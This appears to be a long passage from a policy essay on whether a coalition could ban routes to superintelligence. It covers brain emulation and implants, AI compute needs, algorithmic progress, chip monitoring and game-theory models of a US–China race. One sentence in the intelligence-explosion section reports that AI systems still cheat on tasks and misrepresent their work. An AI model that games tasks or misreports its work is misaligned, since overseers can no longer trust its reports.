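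Recording has improved too, but it faces physical limits that mapping does not. Mapping can image a dead brain over several years, but recording requires a living one, which moves and scatters light. In a mouse, microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion measurements per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues think such complete recordings will probably never be possible. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody has shown to work for a mammal.

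### How well the simulations match the animal

The best evidence that brain emulation might work comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons and their roughly 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took the connections from a wiring map of the fly brain and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using known responses of flies to sugar. The model's predictions matched experimental results in 91% of 164 cases, mostly about feeding and grooming.

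This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the optimistic essay *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* goes too far in treating it as confirmation that a fly brain's structure alone largely determines how it works. The tests concentrated on two circuits that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model also has no body, no hormones and no ability to learn. Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report, so its account of the model is not independent.

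At the other extreme, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also train AI systems). The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from brain scans made up of three-millimetre cubes. It then tuned the model until its activity resembled a person's scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. A scan at that resolution averages the activity of many neurons, so very different circuits could have produced the same scan. The experiment shows that computers can handle the number of neurons, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can emulate a particular brain.

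In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) announced a supercomputer model of mouse cortex for virtual experiments. No one has yet emulated a whole mouse brain.

### Cost and time for a mouse and a human

In 2023, the medical charity Wellcome published *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the plan estimated $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million. Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

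An emulation would cost more than a connectome because it also needs recordings and a lot of modelling. Schons thinks researchers could emulate a fruit fly or a young fish within three to eight years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates aren't independent. If that first step succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it until the end of the century.

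The human budget looks low even by his own figures. Scaling up from the mouse, he puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, more than he allows for the entire emulation. The two estimates can both be right only if mapping becomes much cheaper in the meantime. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. But the projection is based on the small neurons of flies and fish, and proofreading a single mouse neuron currently costs about $1,000.

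AI might shorten these timelines, as it has already sped up tracing. Schons doubts that it will speed up everything, because much of the work is cutting, staining and imaging tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. If he is right, AI will probably reach superintelligence long before emulation could, unless a coalition stops it. A ban on AI would then make emulation more important and give people a reason to fund it. Some researchers already hope that a machine built like a human brain would share human values more reliably than other AI.

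### Would an emulation be cleverer than a person?

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary intelligence. Chalmers makes this point by asking whether a technique is "extendible", meaning that improving it yields a more intelligent system. Machine learning probably is, since improving a learning algorithm can produce a more intelligent machine. Emulation is not clearly extendible, because making an already accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He concludes that emulation could help people reach greater-than-human intelligence, but that they would also need some other method.

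One possible method is speed. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would get through a fifty-year career in about 18 days. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, and a fast mediocre chemist would still have mediocre ideas. But speed would remove one obstacle to the genetic route, that a person has only one lifetime to master every field. A fast emulation of a brilliant person might come close to superintelligence in practice, even if it never had a thought the original could not have had.

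Another method is to copy an emulation many times. A thousand emulations of a leading scientist could divide a problem among themselves and work without sleeping. Under Bostrom's early definition, they would be an organisation rather than a single superior intellect, though that difference might not matter to a government facing such a workforce.

Both methods need a lot of hardware. Schons estimates that one simple human-scale model would take about 20,000 modern GPUs, which would spend much of their time waiting for data. A thousand copies would take 20 million. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have a scientist's memories or training. It would have to learn everything first, but the brain models built so far can hardly learn.

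The most direct way to exceed human intelligence is to modify the emulation. Researchers could add neurons or change the strength of connections, test the result, and restore a saved copy if a change did harm. This would be far faster than experimenting on people, but most random changes to a working brain make it worse, and improvements may be hard to find. Bostrom thinks that drugs, which also alter how neurons signal, will probably not raise human intelligence much. This is only weak evidence against modifying emulations, because an emulation allows far more kinds of change than drugs do. Modification is the best reason to count emulation as a route to superintelligence, but it could begin only once an emulation worked.

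### What implants can do now

Brain–computer interfaces can translate the electrical signals of neurons into commands, such as those that move a cursor. The most precise ones use electrodes inside the brain. Researchers have long used the Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff electrodes that can keep working for years but usually distinguishes well under 150 neurons.

The company Neuralink makes a newer implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first three participants, all paralysed in their arms and legs, had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total, recently averaging 6.5 hours a day. In one participant, some threads pulled out of the brain after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software to compensate. Neuralink announced in September 2025 that 12 people had received the implant, and in January 2026 that 21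 were taking part in its trials.

The three participants controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, roughly equivalent to picking the correct square out of 256 once every second. That rate can let someone who cannot move their hands use a computer, but it is slow compared with what a healthy person can do. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits per second, though they measure the rate differently. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients.

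### Would a better implant lead to superintelligence?

Vinge hoped that linking people to computers would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a machine from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain. He thought a crude connection might be enough at first, because people could learn to use it. A connection to the optic nerve might eventually carry a million bits per second, but it would require placing an enormous number of electrodes very precisely.

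Bostrom disagrees, for reasons listed in *SRG 4*. Brain surgery is risky, and healthy people already have excellent ways of getting information in and out of their heads. The retina alone sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second. Bostrom also thinks the brain's processing is the bottleneck. Someone who can read a physics textbook in a day still needs months to understand it, and putting the text into their brain faster would not help. One person also could not download another's knowledge, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

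Vinge could answer that the computer might think as well as deliver information, but then most of the intelligence would be in the computer. One member of the reading group made the same point about teams of people and AI. An implant would give a person a convenient way to talk to a superintelligent AI, but the AI would be just as capable if the person used a keyboard. A coalition that had blocked superintelligent AI would therefore have little to fear from the implant.

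The exception would be an implant that replaced parts of the brain with something better. Chalmers counts people with such implants as partly artificial. The more of the brain engineers replaced, the closer they would come to building an emulation inside a living person, and they would need the same knowledge of how neurons work. Bostrom therefore seems right about the implants that exist or are likely soon, and these do not need a prohibition of their own.

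### Equipment, staff and secrecy

Scanning a human brain would be very hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel, and they compare the necessary buildings to semiconductor factories. The raw images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. No private group could assemble this equipment secretly, and a government would have trouble hiding the purchases.

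Newer methods might make the work less conspicuous. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging tiny structures until they are visible under an ordinary light microscope. One fast light microscope for expanded brains costs only $175,000 to $250,000, though its images aren't yet detailed enough to trace every neuron. A sharper system imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 90,000 microscopes ten years. The microscopes would have to become hundreds of times faster before a covert project could fit into an ordinary laboratory building.

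The people who do this work are also few enough to keep track of. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Intelligence services might notice if several dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. However, some already work openly towards human emulation in the private sector, including Shiu, who joined the company Eon Systems.

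A finished emulation would be much easier to hide than the project that made it. The model would take up perhaps one to three petabytes, which fits on about a hundred large hard drives, and a thief would not need to repeat the scan. Running it would be harder, because the chips would need enough memory to hold the whole model. That means roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of the best current GPUs, even if the owner was willing to run it slowly. International limits on AI chips would therefore restrict emulation too.

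Brain implants require surgeons, hospitals and specialised factories, and an ordinary X-ray can reveal them. A government could hide a small group of volunteers with implants at a military hospital, but this would do little to help it reach superintelligence.

### Medical uses and existing rules

The same connectomes that would help build an emulation also help scientists study how brain wiring changes in disease. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop ways to map connections across whole brains. Many doctors and patients would oppose a ban on connectomics because it would stop this work.

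A ban limited to scans of human brain tissue above a certain size would do much less harm. For example, it could permit scans of up to one cubic centimetre, which is about a thousand times the largest human sample mapped so far at the level of synapses but less than a thousandth of a brain. Surgeons could still send tissue removed during epilepsy operations to researchers. But mouse research would also remain legal, and anyone who learned to emulate a mouse would have solved most of the scientific problems. The coalition would then be relying on the human scan being expensive and hard to hide.

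A rule could allow brain implants for paralysed people and forbid them for healthy ones, but companies would keep improving the medical versions, and the same hardware would work in anyone. Doctors would also have to decide whether treating poor memory in old age counts as medicine or enhancement.

Existing rules on neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) mostly protect the people who use it. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and require explicit consent, and it advises against non-medical use by children. Unlike a treaty, it isn't binding. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information obtained from it, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. In the United States, companies need permission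 from the Food and Drug Administration to test a brain implant in people. None of these rules limits how much of a dead person's brain a laboratory may scan, or what it may run on a computer afterwards.

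## Artificial intelligence: what a project needs and how fast the need shrinks

A company with enough money can already obtain the specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled staff it needs to train a leading AI system. Governments can control the chips most easily, because very few factories can make them. That control weakens as researchers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Published estimates suggest that the compute required falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 a year.

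### What a leading project uses

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they train the network further on narrower material, such as maths problems whose answers a program can check.

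Pre-training takes about six operations per weight for each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), so

compute ≈ 6 × weights × words.

Training a network with a trillion weights on 20 trillion words of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth over the last decade at about fourfold a year.

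Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed, 32,000 chips would take three months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the servers and cooling roughly double that, so the site would draw about 45 megawatts. Companies already run much larger sites and are building some that will draw a gigawatt or more, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

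Besides chips for the final training run, developers need chips for experiments and people to design those experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the leading companies employ thousands of researchers and are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

Data is the easiest of these inputs to hide. Twenty trillion words take up about 100 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives, and much of the text is public. But the supply may run short for everyone, as Chan and colleagues expect the internet to grow too slowly to support the present pace of progress after 2028. Developers have started generating their own training data, which works best in fields such as programming, where a computer can quickly check the result.

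### A point of control that genetics lacks

A covert AI project has to obtain thousands of chips that almost nobody can make, whereas a covert genetics project could use ordinary fertility clinic equipment and published methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the chips' fast memory and the machines that print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature, so a private group cut off from this supply could not replace it, and most governments could not do so quickly.

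States could therefore count chips as they leave the factory and track them to their buyers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A covert project might split its training among several small, inconspicuous sites, but it would still need the chips. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to superintelligence, but the point about factories rests on the industry's concentration, which is not in dispute.

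Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Even if a coalition located 99% of five million H100s, someone with the remaining 50,000 could repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, researchers call that a tenfold gain in efficiency. The gain might come from a better network design, a better training procedure or better data. Few researchers can afford to train old and new methods side by side at full size, so most estimates of these gains come from statistical analysis of models that other people have built.

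Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation relating each model's error in predicting standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles, to its size, its data and its year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, each year, which people usually round to 3. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor of about 2 to 5.

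Predicting text is a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They found an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate depends heavily on k, and the three families gave results anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year.

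In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on an index that averages ten tests, he measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

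### Why the rates differ

The figure of 3 covers only pre-training, while the higher figures include some of the gains from post-training. Scher's data also come from a later period, when developers were improving post-training quickly.

The biggest difference is between catching up and leading. Scher measured how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Such a developer can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. Scher included distilled models because real developers will use whatever models exist, whereas the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues left out those it could identify.

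Scher's method is also sensitive to noise. His main results for individual levels ranged from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000. One commenter claimed that the results were driven by two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. A better objection is that newer models may have trained on material resembling the tests. Many also use more compute when answering, which the comparison does not count. Scher expects about 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

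Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author worked on some of these studies, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though guesses by people close to the work don't improve the underlying data. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of a factor of about 4 a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

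For a covert project, the high figures apply mainly to catching up with the best models that existed before the ban. The project could learn from those models, so matching them would take fairly few resources. Nobody has built a superintelligence for it to copy, so beyond that point it would have to make its own advances, and the slower rates for leading developers are a better guide.

### Whether the rates would hold under a ban

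All these rates come from a period of open competition, when compute budgets grew each year and thousands of researchers shared ideas. Both conditions seem to matter. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with and without various innovations to see where the gains had come from. Most innovations helped only a little, and the largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

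The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the size of leading models in 2023 and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same 2.6 from slightly different totals, and treats it as the part of the gain that does not depend on scale. Over eleven years, it comes to about 9% a year.

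In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold gain over the whole period, or at most about 1.5 times a year. If that is typical, a covert project with few chips would benefit much less from new methods than the published rates suggest. The evidence is limited because their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and they extrapolate to around 10²³. They also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI's author thinks may account for much of the recent progress. He points out that capabilities rose during a recent year in which training compute hardly grew.

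A ban would also reduce experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on the compute researchers have for testing ideas. That assumption is partly meant to simplify the mathematics, but if it is roughly right, cutting off the chips would also slow the discovery of ways to do without them. Secrecy would have a similar effect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that smaller developers catch up more slowly when leading companies keep their advances to themselves, though progress shared across the field still helps them in the long run.

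A shortage of compute could also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people with a fixed supply of compute might develop algorithms that get more and more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Companies with huge data centres have had little reason to try this, so past rates of progress cannot show how well it would work.

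### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone download and run it. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a small cluster. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which could fit on sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A cluster that small would escape monitoring even under the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

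A coalition could forbid people to use a released model, but it could not find every copy. It also could not be sure that a developer had deleted an unreleased model, because training normally involves many copies of the weights on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Open models are not far behind closed ones. On the index Scher used, xAI's closed model Grok 4 passed a score of 65 on 9 July 2025, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so on 29 September, twelve weeks later. This is a single comparison, now a year old. The true lag was probably longer, because Scher's data omit closed models whose training compute outsiders could not estimate. Scher and colleagues guessed that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

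A ban would therefore have to account for covert projects that start with the best publicly available model. Such a project could modify the model, or use it to write training data and code. If the model could only help with such tasks, the project would still need large training runs to improve it much further. A model that could do AI research by itself would be far more dangerous, because its copies could look for better methods on hardware that the coalition was not watching. On the present evidence, a coalition that saw a closed model reach this level might have only a few months to prevent the release of an open equivalent.

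### How little hardware might be enough

People who expect superintelligence to need enormous compute cite the field's history. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. The work on scale by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many of the algorithmic gains also depended on that growth. According to Epoch AI, a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many innovations that look good in small tests disappoint in large ones. A group without large clusters could not tell which of its ideas were worth pursuing.

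But a capable model already needs far less compute than the record. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,300 H100s, costing around $40 million in total, could do that in three months. Many companies and almost any state could afford this.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the requirement to fall much further, because he thinks superintelligence will come from a method that learns more like the human brain. His main evidence is the brain itself, which runs on about 20 watts. A person grows up hearing perhaps a few hundred million words, while a leading AI system trains on trillions. Byrnes also argues that much of the brain learns with a single general procedure, which researchers might discover and write as a fairly short program.

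A rough calculation shows why this worries people who favour controlling chips. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest training runs use today. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about five years, or 160 in six months. The brain figure is a common guess and could be a hundred times too high or too low.

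The brain proves that a very efficient learning system can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to designing one. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. As with emulation, matching one brain would not be enough for superintelligence, so a project would still need more hardware or a way to improve the method.

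Nearly all the evidence for large requirements comes from current kinds of neural networks, so it can't rule out a different method that needs less. For the next few years, a project will probably need large amounts of compute, because that approach is producing results and the alternative does not yet exist. Over several decades, this is much less certain. Barnett treats a radically more efficient method as speculative, but its discovery as almost impossible to reverse. Chip controls would do little against such a method, so a coalition would have to rely on preventing the research itself.

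### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon usually assume that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks supporters of this idea have not justified the growth they predict. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He argues that such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a time and then level off, as the world's population is now expected to do.

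Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased their spending, while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. He says machine researchers would not solve this, because they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

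Economists can quantify this objection. Suppose doubling the total research ever done on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes about 35% longer than the one before, and progress slows as Thorstad expects. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time, even though ideas are still getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that, with no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The data are limited, and other estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

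Other obstacles are likely, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a share p of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task is done 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Speeding up nine-tenths of a task can therefore make it at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow parts might be experiments that need more chips or training runs that last for months.

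Results from 2026 have weakened Thorstad's case but not refuted it. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. By Thorstad's formula, making 26% of the work instantaneous would speed up the work overall by only about 1.35 times, but the share is rising fast. These are the company's own figures, and some of Chan's co-authors work at Anthropic or OpenAI. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion. They also report that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

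Success in AI research might not carry over to every other field either. A program can test code in seconds, but a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. AI systems could therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming years before they do so in nearly every field. After reviewing the evidence on compute, a writer for Epoch AI now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before, though he does not rule it out.

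Thorstad's objections are strongest against forecasts of superintelligence within months of the first human-level system, and much weaker against forecasts that it will arrive over a few decades. By his own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. If he is right about the pace, governments have more time to organise a ban, but any ban would have to last longer.

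## Whether rival states would agree to a ban and keep to it

A ban on superintelligent AI would need the support of at least the United States and China, because companies in the two countries build nearly all the leading systems. Whether either country would stop while the other might carry on depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence would be and how well it can check what the other is doing. Many American officials and writers assume that neither would, and they may be right.

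### When racing pays

Two rival states deciding whether to race to build a superintelligence could face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. A state that is sure everyone else is keeping a ban therefore still has a reason to break it in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in an assurance game.

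*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that can produce either game. If neither state builds a superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. A state that builds one and keeps control of it gains as much as its rival loses. If the builder loses control, both states suffer a catastrophe. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

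Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90, and both governments believe that the builder has a 5% chance of losing control. A state that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, while the state that holds back can expect −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe, worth −4.5. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

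| 5% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by racing whether or not B races, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −4.5, when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both governments come to believe that the chance of losing control is 20%.

| 20% chance of losing control | B holds back | B races |
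|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because racing alone would cost it 10. It would still race if B did. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and only the governments' belief about the danger has changed. The switch happens when the chance of losing control reaches

value of winning / (value of winning + size of catastrophe) = 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.

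If a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, a state would prefer a ban to racing once it put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. If the catastrophe were 99 times as bad, that threshold would fall to 1%.

This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because a state that considers cheating on a rival that is holding back is in no danger of losing. People who call a treaty hopeless usually stress that harm. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a state a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so the temptation to break out of any agreement would be too great. The fear of losing does affect how much trust a state needs before it will hold back itself. In the second table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be 62% sure.

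Fear of the technology can partly make up for a lack of trust. If both governments put the chance of losing control at 12%, just above the switching point, each would have to be about 81% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If they put it at 20%, as above, being 44% sure is enough. Better verification would therefore help most when governments are moderately worried about superintelligence.

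The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes the chance of losing control is 5% and B believes it is 20%. A will race whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will race as well, even though it dreads the race. Campaigners would therefore need to persuade whichever government is less worried about losing control.

### Leaders, laggards and repeated choices

The essay's model counts only the danger from the first system. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, compares two other assumptions in a game about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A state that starts the process gains 1 but causes expected damage of 1.5 to each of the two states. If the damage from two projects adds up, a state loses by starting even when its rival has already started. If the danger is the same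 however many projects there are, a state whose rival has started gains by starting too, because its choice doesn't change the damage.

Conitzer compares the second case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. A candle lit by either could burn down the whole house, so if one tenant lights candles, the other may as well do the same. He finds it strange that sensible people would end up in this situation, and suggests that they got used to lighting small, harmless candles before the shops began selling dangerous ones. AI companies and governments may similarly be racing out of a habit they formed when AI systems were much weaker.

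The think tank RAND has published a model with more room for policy. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a cautious and an accelerated programme. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The choice is a prisoner's dilemma when

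(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

where A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, c is the shared cost of accelerating, and x is the chance that a cautious country still finishes first against an accelerating one. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, so the countries can cooperate once they put the shared cost above 16. If B rises to 60, the left side falls to 8. Promising to share the benefits with the country that comes second could therefore do as much for an agreement as greater fear of disaster.

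In this model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so the cautious option is closer to a safety agreement than to a ban. The same is true of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint in which cautious states pause to make their systems safe and one of them then wins. It mainly adds the possibility that one state is ahead. In the preprint's model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control.

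Under the paper's formulas, if two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, it will always pause when its rival does. The weaker state will cheat unless a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. In this model, a ban is more likely to fail because the weaker state cheats than because the stronger one refuses to join.

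Models of this kind can identify which beliefs would make a ban rational, but not whether governments hold them. Two of the seven people who wrote the preprint work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though the preprint's equations are public and anyone can try other numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, because a superintelligence might start a war, escape control or upset a state's own political system. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Root of RAND, similarly finds that taking risks to human survival into account could make cooperation possible.

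States would have to choose restraint year after year. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish a cheater in the next round. This works less well for AGI because a successful cheater might end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and caution brings greater benefits in the meantime. For example, if the temptation to finish first outweighs the shared harm by 6 units, but caution yields 1 unit more per round than acceleration, cooperation holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 14%. A ban would therefore be easiest to keep while the banned technology was still far away, and harder as legal research and hidden work brought it closer.

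Elections add another difficulty. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party may put staying in office ahead of the country's long-term interest. A ban signed by one American president would last only if every later president kept to it.

### The claim that nobody is choosing

Some people think these calculations make no difference, because competition decides which technologies people build. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued this in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The essay compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to the captain of a ship. *Human agency at stake* summarizes Mechanize's argument as the claims that people discover technologies that were always possible rather than choosing what to create, and that societies do not control how their technology develops.

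The history of simultaneous invention gives the first claim some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the same patent office on the same day in 1876, so the world would still have had telephones if Bell had given up. But this shows only that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention. A coalition would be trying to stop all the inventors at once, and the telephone example doesn't show whether that would work, because no government wanted to stop the telephone.

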